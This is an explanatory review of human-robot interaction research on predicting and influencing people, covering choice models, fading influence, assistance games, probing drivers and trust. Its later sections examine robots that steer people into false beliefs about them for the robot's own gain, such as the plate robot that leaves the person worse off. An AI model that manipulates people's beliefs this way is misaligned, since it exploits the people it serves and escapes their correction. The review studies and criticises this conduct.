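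Kwon and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual choices on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. Prospect theory scored −8.7, and the noisily rational model, which predicted an even split, scored −1.3. If the logarithms are natural, a score of −1.3 means that about 85 per cent of people chose the stable tower.

In another study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5 or 95 per cent), how much people knew about that chance, and whether they had to decide within eight seconds. Most people stopped in every condition, although accelerating was the better choice when the chance of a red light was 5 per cent. The two models predicted equally well at 95 per cent (p = 0.67), and prospect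 theory did better at 5 per cent (p < 0.001).

The evidence for better prediction is weaker than these p-values suggest. Kwon and colleagues appear to have fitted and scored each model on the same choices, which favours the model with more parameters. The test for the 50 people in the tower study has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 random draws of the model's parameters rather than the number of participants. More draws would have made the result more significant without any new data about people.

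A smaller laboratory experiment avoids both problems. Ten people built towers with a robot arm that used one model or the other to predict which cup they would reach for. They built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials, so when the model predicted the unstable tower, the arm often went for the same cup as the person. With the prospect-theory model, the pair finished sooner (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05) and the arm travelled less far (t(9) = 2.24, p < 0.05). Participants also felt more efficient with this model, though their preference for it was only marginally significant (p < 0.07).

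The choice rule matters most when two options are nearly equal in value, such as 20 and 21 points. When Kwon and colleagues made one option much better, drivers chose it 93 per cent of the time. The person's options are also close in value at the persuasion threshold in the plate task.

A robot that assumes the wrong choice rule for a person can misread the person's beliefs as well as their actions. If a driver knows that the chance of a red light is 5 per cent and stops anyway, a robot that models the driver as noisily rational would infer that the driver thinks the chance is much higher. The robot might then try to correct a belief that the driver does not hold.

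### Influence that wears off

People can also change how they respond. Sagheb and colleagues tested this with a simulated autonomous car that received more reward the more it slowed the human driver. The car planned each meeting as a leader-follower game, in which the person sees the car's plan and chooses the best response. Participants met it 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, and earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions.

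In the online version, 45 people watched the start of each meeting and then chose to yield or pass. Sagheb and colleagues report test statistics for the change between the first and last meetings, and we can work out from them how many people switched. If *a* people switch from yielding to passing and *b* switch the other way, the size of the statistic is (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*), and only one pair of whole numbers fits each result.

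| Setting | Statistic (size) | Switched to passing | Switched to yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 4.583 | 21 | 0 |
| Intersection | 3.838 | 20 | 2 |
| Roundabout | 1.155 | 8 | 4 |

These counts also reproduce the published statistic of 5.798 for the three settings combined. Within a dozen meetings, nearly half of the participants had stopped yielding on the highway. The share of people who passed the car rose by 32 percentage points across the three settings. Behavior at the roundabout changed little because few people yielded there to begin with.

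Ten other people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, after practising alone until they reached expert scores. In all three settings, they got further along the road in their last meeting than in their first. The average gain, calculated from the test statistics, was 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes on the highway, 1.0 at the intersection and 1.8 at the roundabout.

The car kept acting as if each meeting were the first. Online participants learned to ignore its manoeuvres, and those at the wheel learned to anticipate and avoid them. Since everyone drove in all three settings, some had already met the car 24 times when they began the last one, so the effect of its manoeuvres may have faded more slowly than the 12 meetings in each setting suggest.

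### A strategy that the robot cannot see

Sagheb and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a human model with two hidden parts. The person's current strategy, z, might be to drive defensively. The rules by which they change strategy, φ, might be to slow down whenever the car merges in front of them. With x for the state of the task, and a prime for the next step, the model is

- u_h = π(x, z)
- z′ = g_s(x, u_r, u_h, z, φ)
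- φ′ = g_l(x, u_r, u_h, φ)

In the first line, the strategy determines the person's action. In the second, the robot's behaviour shifts the strategy, in a way that depends on the person's rules. In the third, the rules change as the person gains experience. For example, a driver who has slowed down for the car several times may adopt a new rule and speed up to stop it merging.

The robot sees x and the person's actions but not z or φ, so its problem is a mixed-observability Markov decision process. The robot keeps a probability distribution over z and φ, updates it after each action, and plans for the highest total reward over all the meetings. It may therefore skip a merge that would work today if merging again would teach the driver to resist. It may also try an action partly to find out what sort of driver it has met.

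Sagheb and colleagues derive earlier methods by removing parts of this model. If z is the robot's own plan, which the person can see, and φ is empty, nothing is hidden and the model reduces to the leader-and-follower game. In other methods, the robot learns a person's strategy from repeated interaction, but φ stays constant. The robot also acts on a single best estimate, as if its uncertainty would be resolved at the next step, so it has no reason to experiment.

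The trusting model also fits this scheme, although Sagheb and colleagues class it with the game-theoretic methods. In the trusting model, z is the person's belief about θ_r, and φ is their learning rule, including the assumption that the robot is not trying to influence them. Losey and Sadigh hold φ fixed, so their simulated person never becomes suspicious.

In simulations of 100 meetings, the car using the full model slowed drivers more than the leader-and-follower car did and had fewer collisions. The simulated driver turned aggressive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six meetings, and turned defensive again after a crash. The robot was given these two modes in advance and only had to infer which one the driver was in, which is an easier problem than it would face with a real person.

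### The drone and the driving simulator

Solving the full problem is often too slow, so Sagheb and colleagues also tried a shortcut that looks one step ahead and gives the robot a bonus for keeping the person uncertain about its objective. They tested it with 11 people who walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone flew across their path. Each person encountered the drone 25 times when it used the shortcut and 25 times when it played the leader-and-follower game.

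The leader-and-follower drone always gave way when the person came within a certain distance, while a second drone switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance. The randomizing drone spent less time backing away (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001), a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations per crossing. But this measure depends on the drone's rule as well as on the person, so a drone that sometimes waits until the last moment may back away less even if people don't yield to it more often. The leader-and-follower drone's influence also did not clearly fade. It backed away more in the last eight meetings than in the first eight, but the reported p-value of 0.09 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.18.

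The driving study is a better test because it measured what people did. Twenty participants met an autonomous car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection with each of three controllers: the leader-and-follower game, the same game with random noise added to the car's actions, and a near-exact solution of the full model. In both settings, people made less progress with the full model than with either alternative (p < 0.001). The test statistics imply that the controller accounted for roughly 14 per cent of the variation in progress on the highway and 4 per cent at the intersection. Collisions fell with the full model at the intersection, but on the highway they were about as frequent as with the noisy controller (p = 0.87).

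The noisy controller was a useful comparison because it shows that being erratic is not enough. Participants found the full model's car harder to predict than the other two and said they changed their driving more because of it. But the main tests compare averages over all 30 meetings, so they show that the full model had more influence overall, not that its influence faded more slowly. Sagheb and colleagues support the claim of slower fading with plots and example drives, in which only the full model still slowed people or crossed first at the end. The tests also treat 600 pairings of driver and trial as separate people, which overstates the certainty of the results.

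Mun and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, report that unpredictability narrows safety margins and makes people trust the robot less. Their controller gives influence a weight of β and transparency a weight of 1 − β, and requires the car to complete its immediate task whatever the value of β. In their user study, it performed about as well as controllers that rely on unpredictability, and people trusted it significantly more. Someone still has to choose β, which determines how transparent the car's behavior is.

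### Repairs and what they cost

One remedy is to learn from data how people learn. Tian and colleagues recorded people steering a robot arm, then looked for the starting beliefs and learning rule that made the recorded actions most probable, assuming that people act almost optimally given their current beliefs. In simulations, a robot that used the learned rule taught about as well as one that had the true rule.

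The method needs a lot of data and can fail with people unlike those in the recordings. Tian and colleagues also assume linear dynamics and quadratic rewards to make the calculation feasible. If people do not choose the way the method assumes, as with the driver who stops at a light that will probably stay yellow, the network adjusts the learning rule to compensate. Tian and colleagues warn that the robot could then influence people in unintended ways.

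They also fitted a single average learner to everyone. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a system that models each worker's movements and speed separately over repeated rounds of a task. It assigns varied jobs in the early rounds to see how each person does them, which makes the team somewhat less efficient at first. The system models how people work, but not what they believe about the robot.

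The robot in *AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tracks those beliefs directly. It assumes that a person walking nearby has some idea of its top speed and of how much distance it tries to keep. It computes an equilibrium from its estimates of what the person believes, and uses it to predict both how the person will move and how they expect the robot to move. After each step, it compares the predictions with what happened, corrects its estimates and plans again.

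The method needs no prior data about the person and does not assume that their beliefs will eventually become accurate. In a simulated doorway, a person became cooperative and then aggressive over 15 rounds. In 7 of those rounds, a robot with a standard rule-based predictor came within half a metre of the person, which counted as a collision. Liao and colleagues report that their method made the robot safer and more efficient. But it requires more computation. With two numbers each for the person and the robot, a standard filter of this kind solves the game nine times per correction. The simulated people also followed a script, so the tests do not show whether the method handles changes that the robot causes.

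Replanning at each step helps even when the human model is wrong. In the simplified table game, if a conservative robot and a Fixed person both choose all their forces at the start, the table stops about 76 centimetres short and the robot's cost is 0.59. If both recompute their forces from the table's current position before every step, the cost falls to about 0.30. But replanning corrects only errors that the robot can see. The robot can tell from the table's position that the table is behind schedule, but to detect that the person has learned nothing, it must also compare their actions with its predictions.

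This suggests planning over several human models at once. In the table task, the robot could pull once and then watch how hard the person pushes. A person who has learned from the pull will push more than eight times as hard as one who has not. A Predict person will also push hard at first, so the robot has to keep watching after it starts to push. If the person turns out not to learn, the result is 0.07 worse than without the test, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table of pulls.

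A robot that weighs the models by their probability will take this gamble if the chance that the person is a learner is above 22 per cent, while one that guards against the worst case will never pull. The full model of Sagheb and colleagues also weighs by probability, but over many more possibilities, and the computation it needs grows quickly. If z and φ can each take ten values, there are 100 combinations for one person, 10,000 for two and a million for three. The model also protects only against the kinds of people its designers included.

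The simplest remedy is to fall back on the conservative strategy when the person's actions stop matching the predictions. With a Fixed person, the robot loses almost nothing by doing this, since 0.30 is close to 0.29, the best it could achieve without help. With someone who would have learned from one pull, it loses part of the improvement from 0.30 to 0.05. That person would still learn from a robot that pushes less than they expected, but more slowly.

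A fixed strategy has another drawback over repeated meetings, because people learn to predict it. Mun and colleagues describe drivers who refuse to let a hesitant car merge once they know it will always give way. A conservative car that puts a high weight on avoiding collisions could face the same refusals, even if it has never tried to influence anyone.

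## When the robot does not know the person's objective

A robot often has to help someone without knowing what they want. In an assistance game, the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ_h, the objective parameter that determines the reward. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) explains that the robot therefore has to infer the person's goal from their behaviour, and the person should behave in a way that makes the goal clear.

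Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a version in which the person moves first at every step and the robot sees the move before it responds. Both know how likely each goal was at the start, so the person can work out what the robot believes. The robot has no reason to mislead the person, because the two share every gain and loss, but it can still misread the person and build the wrong thing.

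### The four assumptions in reverse

The exact solution is usually too hard to compute, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Simpler robots make assumptions that resemble the original four human models. The comparison is only an analogy:

| Original model of the person | Counterpart when the robot is uncertain |
|---|---|
| Conservative: already knows the robot's objective | Plan for the worst objective that the person might still have |
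| Optimistic: will believe whatever suits the robot | Plan as if the person's objective will be known after one step |
| Trusting: takes the robot's actions at face value | Literal: treat the person's actions as plain pursuit of their goal |
| Rational: allows for the robot's attempts to influence them | Pragmatic: treat the person's actions as chosen partly to inform |

The analogy is close for the trusting and rational models and looser for the other two. The original conservative robot ignores the person's uncertainty, whereas a worst-case planner weighs its own uncertainty heavily. The two optimistic robots do share the mistake of expecting beliefs to change without effort.

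Planning as if the uncertainty will vanish after one step is known as the QMDP approximation. If b(θ) is the robot's probability for θ, it values an action a in state s at

Σ b(θ) · Q(s, a; θ)

where Q is the total reward that would follow if the robot knew θ from the next step on.

Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the person wants plates and a 0.3 probability that they want bowls. Fetching the right item is worth 1 and fetching the wrong one is worth −1. The robot can also wait, which is worth 0 and reveals nothing, or ask, which has a reward of −0.1 and reveals what the person wants. Fetching plates at once is worth 0.4 on average, while asking and then fetching the right item is worth 0.9 whatever the person wants. A worst-case robot therefore asks, which is also the best plan. A QMDP robot values waiting at 1 because it assumes it will know the goal at the next step whether or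 not it asks. It makes the same assumption at every step, so it keeps waiting.

The worst-case robot is too careful in other situations. Even if the chance of plates were 0.99, it would still ask, although fetching them is worth 0.98.

A robot must also interpret the person's actions to form the belief it plans with. Lazarski and Fisac use the QMDP approximation throughout and compare a literal robot with a pragmatic one.

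### The ceiling on a literal robot

In one example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. The robot can't tell which shape it is from the person's first block, and puts a second block on top of it. The person and the robot then have one block each left to place. The wide shape needs both blocks beside the tower, and the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Each correct placement earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

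Lazarski and Fisac build the pragmatic robot from a chain of four models, much like the level-k models described earlier:

1. **H0** is a person who pursues the goal as if they were working alone.
2. **R1** is a literal robot, which uses Bayes' rule on the assumption that the person is H0.
3. **H2** is a person who expects to work with R1, and chooses each action partly for its effect on what R1 does next.
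4. **R3** is a pragmatic robot, which uses Bayes' rule on the assumption that the person is H2.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape and puts their block beside the tower. H0 would always do this for the wide shape. For the tall shape, H0 would do it half the time, because the order of the two blocks doesn't matter. If b is R1's prior probability that the person wants the wide shape, its new probability is

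b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. It assumes a perfectly rational person, and allowing for mistakes only lowers the result. With a prior of 0.2, R1 ends at 0.33.

R1 adds its own block beside the tower only if this probability is above 1/2, which requires a prior above 1/3. With a lower prior, R1 puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Putting their own block on top instead would not help the person, because R1 would then be certain that they wanted the tall shape and would complete it by putting its block beside the tower.

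Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term because nothing the person can do would correct it. Having the robot assume that the person is more rational does not help, since a perfectly rational person who wanted the tall shape might also have started beside the tower.

The same problem arises whenever every good action for the true goal is also good for another goal. If the true goal has k best actions and the other has m, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). When k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing.

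### How pragmatic reading removes the ceiling

The pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling by considering what each placement would lead R1 to do. Let x be the probability that R1 answers a block beside the tower with another beside it, and y the probability that it answers a block on top with another on top. H2 then expects these scores:

| The person wants | Block beside the tower | Block on top |
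|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 2x | −2y |
| Tall shape | 2(1 − x) | 2(1 − y) |

A person who wants the wide shape always does better by starting beside the tower, while one who wants the tall shape does better by starting on top as long as x is greater than y. This condition holds because R1 makes occasional mistakes, and makes more of them when it is less certain. A block on top makes R1 certain that the person wants the tall shape, but a block beside the tower leaves it somewhat uncertain. With a prior of 0.2 and a rationality parameter of 1 for R1, x is 0.34 and y is 0.12, so a person who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.32 from starting beside the tower.

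A perfectly rational H2 who wants the tall shape therefore never starts beside the tower. When R3 sees a block there, it concludes that the person wants the wide shape and adds another block beside the tower. In this limit of perfect rationality, R3 becomes certain of the wide shape as long as its prior for that shape is above zero.

The argument depends on R1 making mistakes. If R1 always chose its best action and the prior were below 1/3, R1 would complete the tall shape after either placement. H2 would then have no reason to prefer either placement, so R3 could learn nothing from H2's choice.

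Lazarski and Fisac plot both robots' beliefs, computed without human participants. As the assumed rationality of the person, β_h, rises, the literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling and the pragmatic robot's approaches certainty. But how high β_h must be for this depends heavily on the prior. A hand calculation from their formulas, again with a parameter of 1 for R1, shows that R3's belief passes one half at a β_h of about 2.7 if the prior is 0.2, and about 270 if it is 0.01. With the lower prior, a person who wants the tall shape gains less than 0.02 points by starting on top, and R3 has to assume that they would act on this difference.

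The paper also suggests a less demanding interpretation, in which "beside means wide" is a convention that both players find natural. People could follow it without calculating anything.

One round of this reasoning solves the whole game under two conditions. First, the best signals for different goals must not overlap, so that each goal has at least one action of its own. Second, after signalling, the pair must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fisac call such games action-separable. No pair can do better than one in which both players know the goal, so a pair that matches this result has an optimal strategy. The QMDP approximation is then exact, because the uncertainty does vanish after one step, as the approximation assumes.

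Their algorithm checks both conditions and, if they hold, lists the signals for each goal. Its running time grows in proportion to the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. However, the first condition rules out cases with more goals than human actions. With three possible shapes and two placements, at least two shapes would have to share a signal, and Lazarski and Fisac leave such cases to future work.

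### People who are not teaching

A pragmatic robot can draw the wrong conclusion from someone who is simply getting on with the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this mistake is worse than the opposite one. For any game with a shared reward, they rank the four pairings from best to worst:

1. a pragmatic robot with a person who teaches
2. a literal robot with a person who teaches
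3. a literal robot with a literal person
4. a pragmatic robot with a literal person

Some of these pairings may tie. The proof compares each pairing with the next. A teaching person does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot plays the best response to a teaching person. With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as a literal person. The proof assumes only this about the person's teaching, not that it is perfect. Finally, a literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot plays the best response to a literal person.

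The block task shows how large the differences can be. These are average scores, calculated by hand for a prior of 0.2 on the wide shape:

| Robot | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot fails people who want the tall shape and happen to start beside the tower. Its average is higher than the literal robot's only if more than half of people teach. If the prior is 0.1, more than 78 per cent of people have to teach.

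To see what real people do, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Participants moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points when stepped on, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group was told that a learner would see their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn money for the learner's points. People in the second group often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

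Milli and Dragan then had each robot guess the reward function from the demonstrations. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. When people were teaching, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, but not significantly. The proof does not predict this, because it assumes the robot's model of a teaching person is correct.

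Part of the explanation is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of them better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. That would still have been better than the literal robot, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

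Giving the pragmatic robot a more realistic model did not help. A mixture of literal and teaching behaviour predicted people's actions far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring objectives. They prove it with an example of nine observations, in which the better predictor gives the true objectives a combined probability of 1/8 and the worse predictor gives them 4/27. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second figure, which would reverse the comparison, but its own tables give 4/27.)

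The example depends on the models treating two objectives as equally likely when one occurs twice as often in the data. If the prior matched the data, the better predictor would also be better at inference. The general point still holds when both models are imperfect, because a model may be wrong about how often people loop over tiles but right about which objective makes looping more likely.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, and therefore gives them more control. The block task supports this. The literal robot averages 1.6 because everyone who wants the tall shape scores 2 and everyone who wants the wide one scores 0, whatever they do. With the pragmatic robot, anyone can score 2 by choosing the right placement. A person who wants the tall shape and gets the wide one can start on top next time.

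The reply changes the standard of comparison from how well people do now to how well they could do once they understand the robot. It does not show that people will learn the convention. Participants in the grid experiment could not have learned it, because they gave their demonstrations without seeing a robot respond. Having people work repeatedly with each robot would test both arguments. The pragmatic robot's responsiveness is also a drawback if the robot assumes the person is highly rational, because one careless placement can then make it certain of the wrong goal.

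### Steering people towards revealing choices

Even a pragmatic robot has to wait for the person to do something informative. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot bring about critical decision points, which are states where people with different goals would do different things next. For example, if the person is making either a salad or a stew, the robot can finish gathering the ingredients that both dishes need. The person then has to put the kale in the bowl or in the pan, which shows which dish they are making.

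The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each, a set of ways in which a person might pursue it. It measures how informative a state s is by adding up the differences between the predicted actions for every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

Here π_i gives the probabilities of the person's next actions if their goal is i, and D measures how far two such distributions differ. At each turn, the robot imagines several steps of its own actions and the person's replies. It looks for a future that makes progress on the task and also brings the person to an informative state. It takes the first step towards that future, observes the person's response, updates its belief with Bayes' rule and plans again. (The printed algorithm adds M to a cost that the robot minimises, which would steer it away from informative states, but the text makes clear that it should seek them.)

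Ghose and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, including several kinds of smoothie, stew and pasta. The person and the robot took turns, and only the person knew the recipe. The robot favoured actions that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon. These actions were useful even if the robot had guessed the wrong recipe, and doing them left the more distinctive steps to the person.

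A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted any. The table gives the average number of extra steps with each method, and the share of the robot's turns that this represents if every extra step was the robot's:

| Method | Extra steps | Wasted robot turns |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 | 7% |
| Seeking the largest change in belief | 7.02 | 55% |
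| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 | 67% |
| Helping with the likeliest goal | 11.0 | 74% |

The robot that sought the largest change in belief often committed itself to ingredients that the recipe did not need. The robot that ignored the history combined items that no recipe used together. With the full method, the robot usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle.

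These results depend on the rules of the simulation. Neither player could wait or repeat an action, so once the robot had done the shared steps, the person had to do something distinctive. A real cook could stop to wash a bowl instead. The simulated person also followed a valid recipe without mistakes and never changed their mind, and the robot had learned to recognise goals from 300,000 action sequences generated from the same recipes.

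Ghose and colleagues also tried two recipes with a real robot arm. Their method needed one extra step for the first and three for the second, while the other methods needed seven to ten. One of the researchers played the person, so these trials show that the method can run on a physical robot, but not how other people would respond to it.

In a second task, the same idea helped a robot catch a hider in a game of hide-and-seek. The two players' rewards are opposed, so this is not an assistance game. The robot knew six to eight routes the hider might be following, but not which one. The robot first let the hider see it, which made the hider turn away towards a place where the possible routes separated. The robot then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went.

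In all four simulated environments, the seeker caught the hider sooner than two simpler seekers did. With real robots, it took 27 steps on average, compared with 66 for a seeker that explored at random and 51 for one that simply approached the hider. A researcher drove the hider along routes chosen in advance. The method relies on the hider resuming the old route after escaping, as a trusting person would. Someone who suspected the seeker had shown itself on purpose could take a different route.

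### Probing only when it is worthwhile

In the kitchen task, Ghose and colleagues gave informativeness ten times the weight of progress, a setting they found by trial and error. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid choosing such a weight by using dual control, a theory from the 1960s about actions that both move a system and reveal something about it.

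An explicit dual controller receives a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. An implicit one receives no bonus, but includes its own future beliefs in the plan:

V(x, b) = min over u_r of [ cost(x, u_r) + E V(x′, b′) ]

Here x is the state of the task, b is the robot's belief about the person, and E is the average over what might happen next. Since the updated belief b′ depends on what the robot will observe, an action that reveals more can lead to better decisions later. The robot therefore probes only as far as it expects the information to reduce its total cost. A QMDP robot would never probe, because it assumes it will soon have the information anyway.

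The equation is too hard to solve exactly, so Hu and Fisac have the robot plan over a tree of sampled futures. For the first few steps, the robot updates its belief along each branch. After that, it plans without expecting new observations, which keeps the tree small.

In one of the method's simulated road tests, a robot car tried to overtake a human driver who might be attentive or distracted and might prefer either lane. The car probed the driver's preference by approaching along the centre of the road, which quickly revealed the preferred lane and kept room to pass on either side. When the driver's preference changed six seconds into one trial, the car turned sharply and got past, while cars using the three planners that did not probe all collided. In another trial, the car overtook in six seconds, but one using a planner that only inferred the driver's equilibrium was still stuck behind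 after ten.

Over sets of 100 trials, the implicit method also balanced safety and performance better than the explicit one, but its collision rate reached almost 15 per cent in the least cautious design. Planning each 0.2-second step took about 0.48 seconds, or 4 seconds with three people on the road, so the method would have to be considerably faster to run on a real car.

In Hu and Fisac's model, the driver reacts to what the car does, but the car's actions do not change the driver's hidden preferences or attention. Hu and Fisac leave that effect to future work. But a real driver also learns from a probe. If the car edges into the lane to see whether the driver will yield, the driver may yield out of courtesy or because they have concluded that the car will merge anyway. A robot that considers only courtesy will overestimate how accommodating the driver is. The probe may also change how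 the driver treats the car in later encounters.

### Uncertainty on both sides

When neither player knows the other's objective, each tries to learn from someone who is also learning. A common simplification, which the conservative robot also makes, is to assume that the other player already knows one's own objective. Soltanian and Zhang (2025) show in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* that this assumption can bias what each player learns.

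A made-up example shows how the bias arises. Suppose each driver's speed is their assertiveness minus half of what they think the other's is. The robot car's assertiveness is 0.8, but the person thinks it is 0.2. The person's assertiveness is 0.6, so they drive at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the robot assumes the person knows its assertiveness is 0.8, it infers that theirs is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If it accounts for their mistaken belief, it infers the correct value, 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

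A robot that wrongly believes the person's assertiveness is 0.9 drives at 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, instead of the 0.5 it would have chosen had it known the truth. If the person assumes that the robot knows their assertiveness, they in turn wrongly infer that the robot's assertiveness is 0.65 instead of 0.8.

In Soltanian and Zhang's method, each player estimates both the other's objective parameter and what the other currently believes about the player's own parameter. The player uses these estimates to predict the other's action, then corrects them after seeing what both players did. If the players start with the same estimates and know each other's learning rules, their estimates continue to match, even though each player computes them separately.

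The researchers simulated two cars crossing at an intersection 300 times, with randomly chosen levels of aggressiveness:

| What each car assumed | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing to infer: both objectives were known | 0 |
| The other car already knew its objective | 12 |
| The other car was still learning | 4 |
| The other car was still learning, with a reward for being understood | 0 |

In the last version, each car's cost also included η times the squared error in the other car's estimate of it. Li and colleagues used the same kind of term for a player who knows everyone's objective, but here both cars were teaching and learning at once. The cars collided once with η at 0.1 and never with η at 1 or 10. A fall from 4 collisions to 0 could still be chance, because even if both versions faced the same 300 pairs of cars, four differences in the same direction give a p-value of 0.125. The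 learning errors are better evidence, since they fell when the cars communicated and fell further as η increased.

The added term rewards a car for being understood but not for learning about the other car. Hu and Fisac's planner has the opposite limitation, because it probes the person but doesn't consider what the person learns from the probe. Sagheb and colleagues' full model, described earlier, covers both effects but often takes too long to solve.

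Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that a robot may not know how a person learns or what they initially believe. In the example of the two drivers, suppose the robot guesses that the person thinks the robot's assertiveness is 0.5, when they think it is 0.2. The robot then infers 0.75 for the person instead of 0.6. This is half the error it would make if it assumed the person already knew its objective.

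## Telling help from exploitation

A robot that can predict what a person will learn can also steer what they learn. Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence only requires that it benefit the robot, so it includes both a robot pulling a table the wrong way, which lowers the person's total cost, and a robot leaving a plate in the kitchen, which makes the person worse off.

### Three tests

We can ask three things about any case of influence:

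1. Is the person better off, by their own reward, than they would be with a conservative robot?
2. Is their belief about the robot closer to the truth afterwards?
3. Would they accept the influence if someone told them about it?

| Result | Better off? | Closer to the truth? | Would they accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate task | No, their reward falls from 4 to 2 | Depends on the prior | Probably not |
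| Table-pushing | Yes | Probably, unless they learn fast and overshoot | Probably |
| Pendulum | The pole was upright for less time, but they did more of the work | No, judging by their ratings | Depends on whether they came to practise |
| Opaque robot | Yes, compared with a transparent robot | No, they guessed its type at chance level | Unclear, since they had no clear preference |

The last column is guesswork, because none of these studies asked people what they would have accepted.

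In the plate task, the true value of θ_r is 0.2. Under the Boltzmann prior, as reconstructed earlier, the person's average estimate moves away from the truth, from about 0.1 to 0.43. Under the uniform prior it moves slightly closer, from 0.75 to 0.67, but the person now rules out every value below 1/3, including the true one. A conservative robot would have brought two plates and left the person with an estimate of about 0.17. The second test, like the first, therefore needs a comparison with a conservative robot, and the plate robot fails that comparison under both priors.

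The first test also depends on what the misleading robot is compared with. A person with no robot would bring two plates in each round and get 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 2, the same as with the misleading robot. They lose 2 points compared with having a conservative robot and nothing compared with having none, so the robot keeps the whole benefit of its presence for itself.

The third test is awkward because telling people about an influence can change its effect. In the table-pushing task, someone who is told why the robot is pulling no longer needs the pull, because the explanation gives them the same information. People can still agree in advance to a general policy, such as that a robot will sometimes stop helping, without knowing when it will.

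### The case for doing less

The main argument for misleading people comes from rehabilitation. If a robot moves a patient's arm through every exercise, the exercises get done but the patient practises less. Losey and Sadigh call over-assistance a common problem, citing a 2014 review of robot-assisted arm therapy after a stroke, and suggest that a robot that accounts for the patient's trust could avoid it. A patient may want both help during the session and a working arm a year later, so the result of the first test can depend on when we measure the reward.

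The pendulum study supports only part of this argument. People did more when the robot unbalanced the pole, but they were young volunteers, and the study measured effort, not recovery or learning. It also compared full help with active hindrance. Testing the argument requires a third condition, in which the robot helps less and says so. If people work just as hard in that condition, the false belief does not increase their effort.

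The argument against such influence is that the designer chooses the reward, and that choice determines which false belief is useful to the robot. A patient might welcome the reward that the pendulum robot gets for keeping people involved. But the plate robot also gains when the person does more, because this saves it effort, and the planning method handles both rewards in the same way. A designer who misjudges what is good for the patient will get little correction if the patient does not know that the robot is influencing them.

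Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people cannot consent to an influence they are unaware of, and may fail to resist it when they would want to. Misleading people may also reduce the trust it depends on, since drivers who repeatedly met the same car that influenced their driving learned to ignore it.

### Failing on purpose

Robots can also influence the other kind of trust, a person's confidence that the robot can do its job. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a person and a robot clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or takes the object themselves.

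The pair earns 1 point if the robot succeeds with a bottle, 2 with the can and 3 with the glass. They lose 4 points if it drops the can, 9 if it drops the glass and none if it drops a bottle. They get no points when the person takes over. If b is the person's probability that the robot will succeed with the glass, the expected score from letting it try is 3b − 9(1 − b) = 12b − 9, which is positive only when b is above 3/4.

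Chen and colleagues' model, the trust-POMDP, is a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the robot plans without seeing part of the state. The hidden part is the person's trust, a single number from 1 to 7. Trust tends to rise when the robot succeeds and fall when it fails, and it falls further from a higher level. The probability that the person lets the robot continue is

1 / (1 + exp(−value of letting it try))

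where b, and therefore the value, increases with trust. For the glass, this probability is about 5 per cent when b is 0.5 and 86 per cent when b is 0.9. For a bottle, it is above 50 per cent whatever the person believes.

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people online and tested it in two experiments, one with 201 people watching videos and one with 20 people working beside a real robot arm. The robot always succeeded in both experiments. The trust-POMDP robot took the bottles first and the glass last, while a robot that ignored trust started with the glass. Human-robot pairs scored higher with the trust-POMDP robot, both online (p = 0.006) and in person (p = 0.004), because people took over less often. With the real arm, they took over the glass 71 per cent less often and never took over the can.

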